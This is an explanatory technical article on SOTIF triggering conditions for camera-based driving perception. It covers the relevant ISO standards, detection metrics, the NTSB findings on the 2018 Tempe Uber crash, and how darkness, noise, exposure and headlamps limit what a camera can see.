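# Triggering conditions in camera-based driving perception: low light, rare scenarios and safety analysis

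## Camera perception and the safety standards for it

Camera-based driving perception is the part of a driving system that uses camera images to determine which objects are ahead, where they are, how fast they are moving and where the road is clear. Cars use it for automatic emergency braking, lane keeping, and steering and speed control on motorways. Self-driving vehicles typically combine it with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The core of camera perception is a perception network, a neural network trained on many labelled images.

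A camera-based driving system can behave dangerously even when every part works as built, so a warning lamp may not come on. A pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road, for example, may appear so faintly in the image that the network does not detect them, and the car drives on. Safety engineers call the darkness in this example a triggering condition and the weakness it exposes a functional insufficiency.

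### From the pedestrian to the brakes

When a woman steps off the kerb at night, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, her clothes reflect some of the light from the headlamps and street lamps towards the car. That light passes through the windscreen and then through a lens, which focuses it onto the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light for a fraction of a second and converts the amount into a number. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can affect the safety of a camera system.

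An image processor turns the numbers from the sensor into a usable picture, or frame. In a typical colour camera each cell records only one colour, so the processor fills in the others. It also suppresses noise and adjusts the brightness. A camera might deliver thirty frames a second.

The perception network computes a list of objects from the frame. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) call this list a world model and distinguish errors of existence, classification and state. The woman may be missing from the list, listed as a cyclist, or listed as a pedestrian with the wrong position or speed.

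The planner, the software that decides what the car does next, works from this list, not from the image. It predicts each object's path and sends a command to the brakes if that path meets the car's own. If the woman is missing from the list, a correctly working planner will compute a path as if the street were empty.

The timing of detections matters as much as the list itself. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops it in about 12 metres. The total is 19 metres if the software needs half a second to confirm the object over several frames and the brakes to build up pressure. The car therefore has plenty of room to stop if the network first detects the woman at 40 metres, but hits her at nearly 30 km/h if it first detects her at 15 metres. The car travels less than half a metre during a single missed frame, so the danger lies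 in a long run of misses or a first detection that comes too late.

### Detections and how to count them

For each object, the network outputs a detection, which consists of a box (a rectangle around the object in the image), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Developers choose a confidence threshold and discard every detection below it. The confidence is not necessarily a probability, so detections with a confidence of 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten.

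To find out how good a network is, testers need images in which they already know the answer. People, often with the help of software, draw a box around every real object in the test images, and these boxes are the annotations. A program then compares the two sets of boxes by their overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

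IoU = shared area / combined area

Suppose the annotated box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6, which counts as a match at the common threshold of 0.5. If the network's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap drops to 0.33. The test program then records two errors, a false detection and a missed object, although the network plainly responded to the woman. Whether such an error would matter on the road depends on what the planner does with a slightly misplaced box.

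A match is a true positive. A detection that matches no real object is a false positive, or in the words of Hoss and colleagues a ghost object. A real object that no detection matches is a false negative. Three ratios follow from these counts:

- Precision = true positives / all detections
- Recall = true positives / all real objects
- Miss rate = false negatives / all real objects = 1 − recall

This example compares the same network at two confidence thresholds on a test set with 100 annotated pedestrians. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

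| Confidence threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 10 | 20 | 89% | 80% | 20% |
| Low | 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 90% | 10% |

The lower threshold halves the miss rate and triples the number of false positives. False positives can cause harm too, although a needless stop sounds much less serious than a missed pedestrian. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from ISO guidance in which an emergency braking system brakes for something that is not there. The driver behind may run into the car, and people inside it may fall. Developers of emergency braking therefore have a reason to keep the threshold high, but the system then misses pedestrians whom the network detects only with low confidence. A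 miss rate means little without the number of false positives at the same threshold. Testers often give that number per image, because they cannot count all the places in an image where the network correctly reported nothing.

### Who is watching the road

The danger of a camera system missing a pedestrian depends partly on whether a driver is also watching the road. The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the most important division for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls the speed at the same time, but the driver has to monitor the road continuously and be ready to take over at any moment, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025). (SOTIF is the safety of the intended functionality; HMIs are human–machine interfaces.)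 From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving under certain conditions and nobody has to supervise it, which is what "automated driving" means here. At Level 3, the driver may turn to something else but must take over on request.

When a driver assistance system misses a pedestrian, a collision follows only if the driver misses her too. ISO works through a similar example, a Level 2 motorway assistant with a second camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if the system steers wrongly, the driver is not paying attention, and the monitoring camera fails to detect the inattention. This offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because the better the assistant drives on ordinary days, the less reason a driver has to keep watching. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe drivers who assume that the system detects objects in all weather, although heavy rain impairs its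 sensors.

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a special case because it does not drive the car and steps in only when a collision is close. If it misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, provided the driver was not relying on it, but if it brakes when no one is there, it creates a new danger. In automated driving, by contrast, there is no attentive driver to make up for a miss, so the car hits the pedestrian unless another sensor detects them. The reserve driver at Level 3 does not help much, because the system must first issue a takeover request, and nothing triggers that request when the system has missed a pedestrian without registering that its view is poor.

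Whether the system should have been driving on that street at night depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which its maker intends it to function. An ODD might include motorways in dry weather up to a certain speed and exclude city streets, snow and fog. When conditions fall outside the ODD, a Level 3 system asks the driver to take over. A manufacturer that includes darkness in the ODD must show that the system is safe in the dark, while one that excludes it must ensure that the vehicle can detect when it has become dark.

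An ODD describes general conditions, while a scenario describes a particular course of events inside or outside those conditions, including the road, the road users, the light and the weather. Van der Ploeg and colleagues use a more formal definition from ISO, in which a scenario is a sequence of scenes, or snapshots of the surroundings, with actions and events leading from one to the next. For example, "city streets at night" could be part of an ODD, and one scenario within it is a woman stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, on a wet road with one street lamp out. Engineers test scenarios because an ODD is too general to test directly.

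### Three standards

Suppose the car does not brake for her. A loose connector may have cut off the camera. The camera and the software may have worked as designed, but the image was too dark. Or the image may have been good enough, but the developers had trained the network on too few images of pedestrians at night. The outcome for the woman is the same in each case, but different documents cover the causes.

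ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) restricts the ISO 26262 series to hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic (E/E) systems, such as a loose connector. These malfunctions include both random hardware failures and systematic failures such as software bugs. The series sets requirements for a system from development to decommissioning and grades them by four integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. The current edition, the second, dates from December 2018. A new edition is being prepared, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope states a limit that applies to the whole approach: the document "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", which includes how well a camera without faults sees at night.

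ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, abbreviated SOTIF. It gives guidance on designing the system, testing it and monitoring it once customers are driving it. The current edition, published in June 2022, is the first. It replaced a preliminary document from 2019 and widened the scope to all levels of driving automation. Work on the next edition is at an early stage, with the study of a working draft beginning in July 2026.

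Functional insufficiencies and systematic faults are hard to separate cleanly. A network that misses people in the dark could be considered a design error, and design errors are systematic faults. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies can be read this way, but justifies a separate standard for them because they call for different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. That assumption is hard to satisfy for a perception network. Hoss and colleagues report from the literature that ISO 26262 implicitly requires a full specification of the function, and that nobody can fully specify perception except by pointing to a set of training data. No engineer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every light, so there is no complete description to check the network against.

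ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the newest of the three standards and covers AI elements in road vehicles. It adapts and extends the other two for these elements, with guidance on safety requirements, training and test data, verification and monitoring in use. The current edition is the first, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. In October 2026, ISO registered the first part of a series of full standards on the same subject, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

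ISO/PAS 8800 covers perception networks because of how it defines an AI model. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, quote its criterion that such a model produces its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". They find this more useful than the broad definitions in other standards and in EU law, but are less satisfied with how the specification connects the network to the vehicle. It leaves hazard analysis to the other two standards and assumes that requirements for the whole vehicle have already been derived. It then requires a traceable link from those requirements to the network, but gives no specific method for making one. An engineer may know that the car must not run over pedestrians at night and that the network's miss rate on night images is 10%, but the specification does not establish whether that rate is low enough.

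Nolte and colleagues also doubt that AI is the main source of the difficulty, because any system that drives in the open world will meet situations its developers did not foresee, whether it uses a neural network or hand-written rules. The example of darkness partly supports their view, since neither approach can recover light that never reached the sensor. Problems with the training data, however, do come from machine learning.

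## What a triggering condition is

ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Whether a condition counts as triggering depends on the system. An unlit street may be a triggering condition for a car that relies on one camera, but not for a car that also has lidar, which supplies its own light.

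A condition is also a triggering condition if it leaves the system unable to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse that makes an accident more likely or more severe. For example, the cabin may be so dark that the driver-monitoring camera does not detect that the driver's eyes are shut.

### From condition to harm

In the standard's causal model, the weakness and the condition that exposes it arise at different times. The functional insufficiency is present from the design stage, as Neurohr (2023) explains in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, and the triggering condition activates it on the road. For the woman stepping off the kerb at night, the chain could look like this:

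1. Functional insufficiency: the network cannot detect a faint, low-contrast figure more than 15 metres away. Nobody notices this by day.
2. Triggering condition: the woman, in a dark coat, steps onto an unlit stretch of road.
3. Output insufficiency: the network delivers an object list without her.
4. Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake.
5. Hazard: the unbraked car is now a potential source of harm.
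6. Hazardous event: the woman is in the car's path, so the hazard can lead to harm.
7. Harm: the car hits her, because neither she nor a driver reacts in time.

The sequence of events can stop at any step. If the camera is the only sensor and misses a person on the road, the incomplete list of detected objects leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls the camera's weakness a single-point functional insufficiency. If a lidar also covers the road, the car drives on only when the lidar misses the person too, and the camera's weakness is then a multiple-point insufficiency.

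ISO calls a condition a potential triggering condition when engineers suspect, but have not established, that it can start such a chain. Neurohr's examples include night, twilight, glare, fog, rain and potholes. Engineers can use this list to decide what to investigate, but they need to establish separately for each system whether these conditions are triggering conditions.

### Two kinds of insufficiency

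An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers required of the system. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can technically do. ISO's example of the first is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, and its example of the second is a sensor's restricted range.

Suppose the developers require the network to detect pedestrians at 40 metres at night. They chose that distance for city driving at 50 km/h, but they also allow the system to drive at 100 km/h on unlit country roads. At that speed the car needs about 62 metres to stop, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared. If the network detects a man at 40 metres, it meets its requirement, but the car still hits him because the required detection distance is too short for that speed, which is an insufficiency of specification.

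Now suppose the car stays in the city at 50 km/h, where the required detection distance of 40 metres is ample. On a dark street, the image is so noisy that the network first detects the man at 15 metres. This is a performance insufficiency, because the requirement was right but the system could not meet it.

The distinction matters because a better camera may fix the city car's problem, while the country-road car needs a lower speed limit or a longer required detection distance.

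The distinction between a specification gap and a performance limitation is less sharp for a trained network. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual lighting because its developer never expected that lighting. If the developer therefore collected no images in such lighting, the omission is a gap in the specification of the training data and also limits what the network can do, so an engineer can reasonably record both.

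### Related notions

Several related terms overlap with "triggering condition" in everyday use. For each term, the table gives an example that is not a triggering condition and a triggering condition that the term does not cover.

| Related notion | An example that is not a triggering condition | A triggering condition that is not an example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The danger that the car behind runs into one that brakes for no reason | A road sign that the network mistakes for a car, so that the system brakes |
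| Component fault | A loose connector that cuts off the camera | Darkness that hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 assistant steers | Glare from a low sun that hides a cyclist during normal use |
| Leaving the ODD | A car that crosses the edge of its permitted area into an equally well-lit street and sees just as well | An unlit stretch of a route on which the manufacturer permits night driving |
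| Corner case (a rare or odd situation) | A man in an ostrich costume who crosses at noon, and for whom the car brakes | Ordinary darkness, which comes every evening |
| Data unlike the training data | A tram in new colours that the network detects without trouble | A barely visible pedestrian at night, although the training set contains thousands of similar images |

ISO calls misuse direct if it could cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car ignores a stop sign. Direct misuse is a potential triggering condition, or part of one. The sleeping driver is a case of indirect misuse, because sleep does not make the assistant steer wrongly but removes the person who could have corrected the steering.

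Switching the system on outside its ODD is also direct misuse, and according to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard explicitly extends the search for hazards beyond the ODD. A manufacturer that excludes night driving from the ODD therefore still has to consider what happens when somebody uses the function at night.

Faults can also be hard to classify. A burnt-out street lamp is not part of the car, so the darkness it leaves is a condition of the scenario. A burnt-out headlamp is a vehicle fault, but ISO allows a scene to include failures of parts of the system, so the poorly lit road ahead might still form part of a triggering condition for the perception network.

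Unfamiliar data may differ very little from the training images. Nolte and colleagues note that slight variations in the input can change a network's output considerably, because these models are highly nonlinear. A frame that looks ordinary to an engineer may therefore cause a missed detection.

### Three hard cases

A detector might miss a pedestrian only when she wears dark clothes, the road has no street lamps and the car is using low beams. It detects her if she wears a light coat, if she stands under a lamp or if the driver switches to high beams. Darkness alone is therefore not enough to cause the miss.

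The triggering condition is the whole combination, because each part of it is necessary. Darkness alone is not a triggering condition, since the detector works in the dark in every other combination. In a note to the definition, ISO allows for the possibility that several conditions may act together. The headlamp setting counts as a condition of the scenario because a scene can include the state of the vehicle, even its tyre pressure.

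A useful description of a triggering condition is specific enough to guide testing but general enough to cover other cases. If an engineer writes only "darkness", the test team may run its night tests with pedestrians in pale jackets under street lamps and find nothing wrong. If the description includes the exact coat, street and date, the condition will never recur. A useful description often names the physical quantity that the parts of the condition all affect. Here, the dark coat, missing lamps and low beams may all reduce the contrast between the woman and her background.

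A condition that only occurs alongside the real cause is not a trigger. Suppose a fleet's records show more missed pedestrians in cold weather. Winter evenings are cold and dark, so darkness could account for all of the additional misses. If the detector performs just as badly on warm, dark nights but well on cold, bright mornings, then cold is not the trigger, though temperature may still help engineers decide which recordings to look at first.

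The same problem can arise when two conditions are both plausible causes. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) separates direct causes of missed lidar detections from confounders, which influence two things at once and make them look causally linked. For instance, dense traffic might increase both the number of misses and the number of objects that hide one another. Some of the apparent effect of hidden objects would then be an effect of traffic. Separating the two effects takes controlled tests or an explicit causal model.

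In the last case, a missed detection makes no difference because the car would have stopped anyway. The network's output was insufficient, but the car did not behave hazardously, so the chain ended after the third step. Whether the darkness is still a triggering condition depends on why the car stopped. If it was stopping for a red light, it avoided the hazard only by luck, and the same miss at a green light would have been dangerous. If the lidar had detected the pedestrian, the car is protected until some condition makes both sensors miss. The criterion in ISO's notes is whether a condition is able to initiate the hazardous reaction, so one harmless outcome is not enough to decide.

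The definition also does not require an injury. If the car drives on and the woman jumps back unharmed, the hazardous behaviour has still happened, and the condition that led to it still counts as a triggering condition.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system, which used radar, lidar and cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system.

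The record of this case points mostly to causes other than darkness, though it is natural to suspect the darkness first. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline summarised here comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

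| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
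| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away, travelling at 71 km/h, but the software discarded her previous positions whenever it changed her classification. Without them it could not tell which way she was moving, so it predicted her path from her current classification alone. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

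The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision already required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had also programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, for fear of false alarms. After that second, the car still could not avoid her within the limit. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

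The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something unknown, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, and states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But according to the NTSB's description of the software, although the system did not assign the goal of crossing to people away from crosswalks, it could still predict a crossing from their movement if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. The missing goal explains why the software was badly prepared for a pedestrian in the middle of the road, but does not fully explain why it misclassified her.

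In the vocabulary of the standard, then, the best-supported triggering condition is a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. It activated several insufficiencies at once. The missing crossing goal, the discarded history and the delayed braking were insufficiencies of specification, since the software did what its developers had designed it to do. The unstable classification looks like a performance insufficiency. No component had broken as far as the data show: the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. (The standard did not exist yet, and it covers series-production vehicles, so this applies its terms in hindsight.)

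The role of darkness is harder to determine. Uber allowed testing at night, and five of the six street lamps near the site were working. Four days after the crash, police had an officer in similar dark clothing stand at the roadside with a bicycle, and the driver of the same car could see her from 194 metres.

A simulation provides the strongest evidence against darkness as the decisive condition. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. That version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, so the data must have contained enough information to save her. However, Uber ran the simulation itself. It had also made many changes to the software, and the result does not show which of them made the difference.

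Some evidence suggests that darkness contributed to the crash. In video from the driving system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car was some 39 metres away. Every classification in the timeline comes from radar or lidar rather than a camera. In daylight, the software might have had a steady view of a walking person and predicted her path correctly. Nobody has reported a daylight replay with the old software, so darkness remains a potential contributing condition for Uber's system.

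The conclusion would probably be different for a car with only that camera. Even if it had detected her the moment she appeared in the video, it would have needed about 38 of the 39 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and Uber's braking limit. Any longer delay would have meant a collision. Darkness would then be the obvious triggering condition to investigate.

In the standard's terms, the operator's inattention was indirect misuse. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. This did not make the software misjudge the woman's path, but it removed the last chance to control the result. The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. A camera was filming the operator, but Uber rarely checked such recordings.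 After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away.

### The four areas

The standard sorts all the scenarios a system could meet by whether they are hazardous for that system and whether its developers know about them. The clause titles of ISO's 2021 draft still include the numbers 2 and 3.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian under a street lamp, whom the car detects reliably in tests | Area 4: an untested kind of night scene that the car would handle well |
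| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, whom the network misses in tests | Area 3: a combination of coat, wet road and oncoming headlamps that nobody has tried and in which the network would fail |

Developers want to shrink Areas 2 and 3. They remove a scenario from Area 2 by changing the system to handle it or by restricting the system's use to avoid it. They shrink Area 3 by finding failures in test drives or simulations, which moves those scenarios into Area 2, where engineers can work on them. A successful search therefore lengthens the list of known problems at first, although the car has not become more dangerous.

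Neither area has to be empty before release. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard, developers must show that the residual risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Counting scenarios would measure this risk poorly, since one common scenario can cause more harm than a hundred that almost never occur. The scenarios in area 3 also can't be listed, because they are unknown. Long test drives can put a plausible upper limit on their risk, and the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods to do this. Nolte and colleagues also call for monitoring to continue once the vehicles are in use.

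Which area a scenario belongs to also depends on whose knowledge counts. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. The company therefore knew the scenario, but its software did not assign such pedestrians a goal of crossing. On that evidence the scenario belonged in Area 2, and Uber was relying on the operator to handle it. The software also erased the tracking history of a woman with a bicycle each time it reclassified her, and that exact failure may well have been in Area 3 until the night of the crash.

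## How darkness and other conditions degrade a camera image

Darkness degrades a camera image because too little light reaches each pixel. Fog, glare and dirt degrade it in other ways, so a remedy that helps at night, such as a longer exposure or stronger headlamps, may have no effect in fog or may make the image worse.

### Light and noise

Light arrives as individual photons. The camera standard of the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), models how a camera turns them into a grey value for each pixel. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them release electrons. The camera converts the electrons' charge into a voltage, amplifies it and digitises it. The number of photons that hit the pixel is proportional to the pixel's area, the exposure time and the strength of the light on the sensor.

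Photons arrive at random, like raindrops on a paving stone. A pixel that collects N electrons on average collects a few more in one frame and a few less in the next, with a typical deviation of √N. Cooling the sensor or improving its electronics cannot reduce this shot noise, according to *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026), because it comes from the light itself. The camera's circuits add read noise, σ, which *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) defines as all noise that does not vary with the incoming light. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes both into account:

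SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

A pixel on a sunlit wall might collect 10,000 electrons. With a read noise of 3 electrons, its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 100, so its brightness fluctuates by about 1%. A pixel on a dark coat at night might collect 25 electrons. With the same read noise, its SNR is 25/√34, or 4.3, and its brightness fluctuates by 23%. Without read noise, its SNR would still be only 5.

A person can remain visible in a noisy image because they cover many pixels. Suppose each pixel on a person's coat collects 25 electrons and each pixel on the road behind it collects 20. The difference of 5 is smaller than its noise of about 8, so comparing one coat pixel with one road pixel reveals almost nothing. Averaging a hundred pixels on each side reduces the noise to 0.8, which makes the difference clear. A perception network can pool pixels in a similar way, but pooling works best for large,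 even areas. Arms and legs only a few pixels wide are lost first, and they may be what distinguishes a pedestrian from a post.

### Three remedies and their costs

A longer exposure collects more photons. Four times the exposure raises the dark pixel from 25 electrons to 100 and its SNR from 4.3 to 9.6. The main cost is motion blur, because the image of a moving object slides across the sensor while the pixels are still collecting light:

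blur in pixels = f · v · t / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, v the object's sideways speed relative to the camera, t the exposure time and d the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an exposure of 30 milliseconds, a man crossing at 1.5 metres per second smears over 4.5 pixels at 20 metres ahead and about 2 pixels at 40 metres. Turning the car causes much more blur, because the rotation sweeps the whole scene across the sensor, whatever the distance. If the car turns through 90 degrees in three seconds, everything smears over about 31 pixels. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) accordingly rates the effect of tight turns as great and that of fast driving straight ahead as small.

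A shorter exposure therefore reduces blur but lowers the SNR. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) describes the same trade-off for head-worn cameras, where shortening the exposure is the main way to reduce blur. Long exposures also add some noise from electrons released by heat in the sensor, but this noise is negligible at the exposure times a car can use.

More gain, or amplification, brightens the picture without collecting any more light. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) states that gain leaves the SNR unchanged because it multiplies the noise along with the signal, which is true of gain applied after the sensor has delivered its signal. *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that gain inside the sensor can help, because most read noise usually enters after the amplifier. Suppose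 the circuits add 1 electron of noise before the amplifier and the equivalent of 10 after it. Without gain, the pixel with 25 electrons has an SNR of 2.2. Tenfold gain shrinks the later noise to the equivalent of 1 electron and raises the SNR to 4.8. More gain than that barely helps, because shot noise now dominates. Tenfold gain also lowers the level at which bright parts of the picture turn plain white, for example from 10,000 electrons per pixel to 1,000.

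Larger pixels each catch more photons, and a camera can get a similar effect by binning, or adding neighbouring pixels together. Binning two by two raises the dark pixel from 25 electrons to 100 and roughly doubles its SNR, to 8.6, but halves the resolution in each direction. A woman 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away would then be about 43 pixels high instead of 85. The loss of detail is smaller than these numbers suggest, because noise may already have hidden fine detail in dark areas. Yang and colleagues calculate that larger bins can resolve more detail in dark areas but lose detail in bright ones. Larger physical pixels avoid the loss of resolution only if the chip grows too, and a larger chip needs a larger lens.

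### Bright lamps and a dark coat in one frame

A street at night contains some of the brightest and darkest things a camera has to record together. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio of the largest signal a pixel can hold to its read noise. A pixel with a capacity of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 3 electrons has a dynamic range of about 3,300 to 1.

An oncoming headlamp that shines at 500 candela towards the camera from a surface of 100 square centimetres has a luminance, or surface brightness, of 50,000 candela per square metre. A dark coat in weak light may have a luminance of 0.05, a million times less. An exposure long enough to collect 25 electrons per pixel from the coat would collect 25 million from the lamp, turning its part of the image white. If the exposure is shortened until the lamp no longer turns white, the coat yields only a hundredth of an electron per pixel.

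Automatic exposure is a compromise between the bright and dark parts of a scene. In the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's model, the camera averages the brightness of a metering area in the previous frame, compares it with a target and adjusts the aperture, exposure time and gain for the next frame. Oncoming headlamps in the metering area raise the average, so the camera shortens the exposure and a pedestrian beside them appears even darker. The correction also arrives at least one frame late, so the first frames at a tunnel exit may be largely white.

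Many car cameras capture a wider range of brightness by combining a long and a short exposure, but a moving object appears in a slightly different place in each. Yang and colleagues propose a different gain for each part of the picture, high in the dark areas and low around the lamps. They estimate that this would extend the range about tenfold. However, setting the gain pixel by pixel would require new readout circuits, which they warn could add enough noise to cancel the benefit.

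### How far low beams reach

Headlamp light spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance, it covers four times the area, so a pedestrian receives a quarter as much. The light she reflects also spreads out on its way to the camera, but her image shrinks in proportion, so this doesn't dim each pixel further. Her image covers a quarter as many pixels, and each pixel gets a quarter as much light.

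A pedestrian's clothing matters as much as her distance. Dark denim may reflect 6% of the light and a pale jacket 60%. In the same part of the headlight beam, the jacket would be as bright at 63 metres as the denim at 20.

To detect a pedestrian, the network needs a difference in brightness between her and the background. On an unlit road she is usually brighter than the background. Under street lamps she may be a dark silhouette against a bright road, and headlamps can then make her harder to detect. For example, if the road behind her has a luminance of 0.5 and her coat 0.1, headlamps that add 0.4 to the coat but hardly reach that road will erase the difference.

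Low beams also have a cutoff, above which they emit little light, to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. *Rationale and Supporting Work for Headlight Test and Rating Protocol* (2015), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how sensitive the beam's reach is to aim. If a lamp 69 centimetres above the road points down by a quarter of a degree, the cutoff is less than 25 centimetres above the road at distances beyond 100 metres, so the main beam lights only the feet and ankles of a pedestrian there.

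Hyzer (2004), in *A Luminance-Based Analysis of Olson and Sivak's 1984 Research on Visibility Response*, reports on 23 young people in a car with US low beams who responded to a pedestrian in dark denim (6% reflectance). They responded at an average of 44 metres when the pedestrian stood on the right and 23 metres on the left, where the beam is weaker. In the camera video of the Tempe crash, the woman becomes visible at about 39 metres, between these two distances.

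Whether that is far enough depends on the car's stopping distance at speed v:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

The table uses the same delay as the earlier examples, t = 0.5 seconds, but slightly gentler braking, a = 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Compared with 44 m (right) | Compared with 23 m (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 14 m | 21 m | 23 m to spare | 2 m to spare |
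| 100 km/h | 14 m | 55 m | 69 m | 25 m too long | 46 m too long |

If the car started braking from 100 km/h, it would still be doing about 67 km/h when it reached the pedestrian on the right. It could stop in time from up to about 78 km/h for the pedestrian on the right and 53 km/h for the one on the left. People take longer than half a second to react, so their limits are lower. *Vehicle Lighting to Enhance Pedestrian Visibility* (2006) gives 40 mph (64 km/h) as the speed above which most drivers cannot stop for a dark obstacle. It adds that a car often only has to slow enough for a crossing pedestrian to leave its path.

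These distances are a rough guide for cameras, because they are averages for human observers with headlamps from the early 1980s, and some observers responded much later. Headlamps have improved since. IIHS measures how far a low beam delivers 5 lux close to the ground. A full moon gives about 1 lux, according to IIHS's *Headlights*. IIHS reports that the average distance in its tests has risen from less than 55 metres to more than 61, but that probably still falls short of the 69 metres needed at 100 km/h. Distances range from 38 to 140 metres, according to Automotive Fleet, so the same camera could have plenty of light on one car and far too little on another. High beams reach farther, but research cited by IIHS found that drivers used them only about half the time on empty, unlit rural roads.

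Hyzer's figures can also be used to estimate how much light a camera would receive. The observers could just identify the pedestrian at an average luminance of 0.014 foot-lamberts, or about 0.05 candela per square metre. At that luminance, a pixel 3 micrometres wide in an ordinary camera with a fast lens (f/1.8) would receive about 12 photons in 30 milliseconds if the light were all green. The real count could be a few times higher or lower, depending on the lamp's spectrum and the sensor's colour filters.

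### Glare, fog, rain, dust and dirt

Most other conditions leave enough light but spoil it on the way to the sensor, so the remedies for darkness are of limited use.

| Condition | Exposure control | Wipers and washers | Headlamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Shrinks the white area but darkens the rest | Help if the glass is dirty | No help |
| Fog | Cannot restore lost contrast | Clear mist from the outside of the glass only | Often add to the haze at night |
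| Rain | Little help | Clear drops from the glass, not from the air | Light up the falling drops at night |
| Airborne dust | Cannot restore lost contrast | Clear settled dust only | Often add to the haze at night |
| Dirt on the glass | No help | Usually work, where the car has them | No help, and may make the dirt glow |

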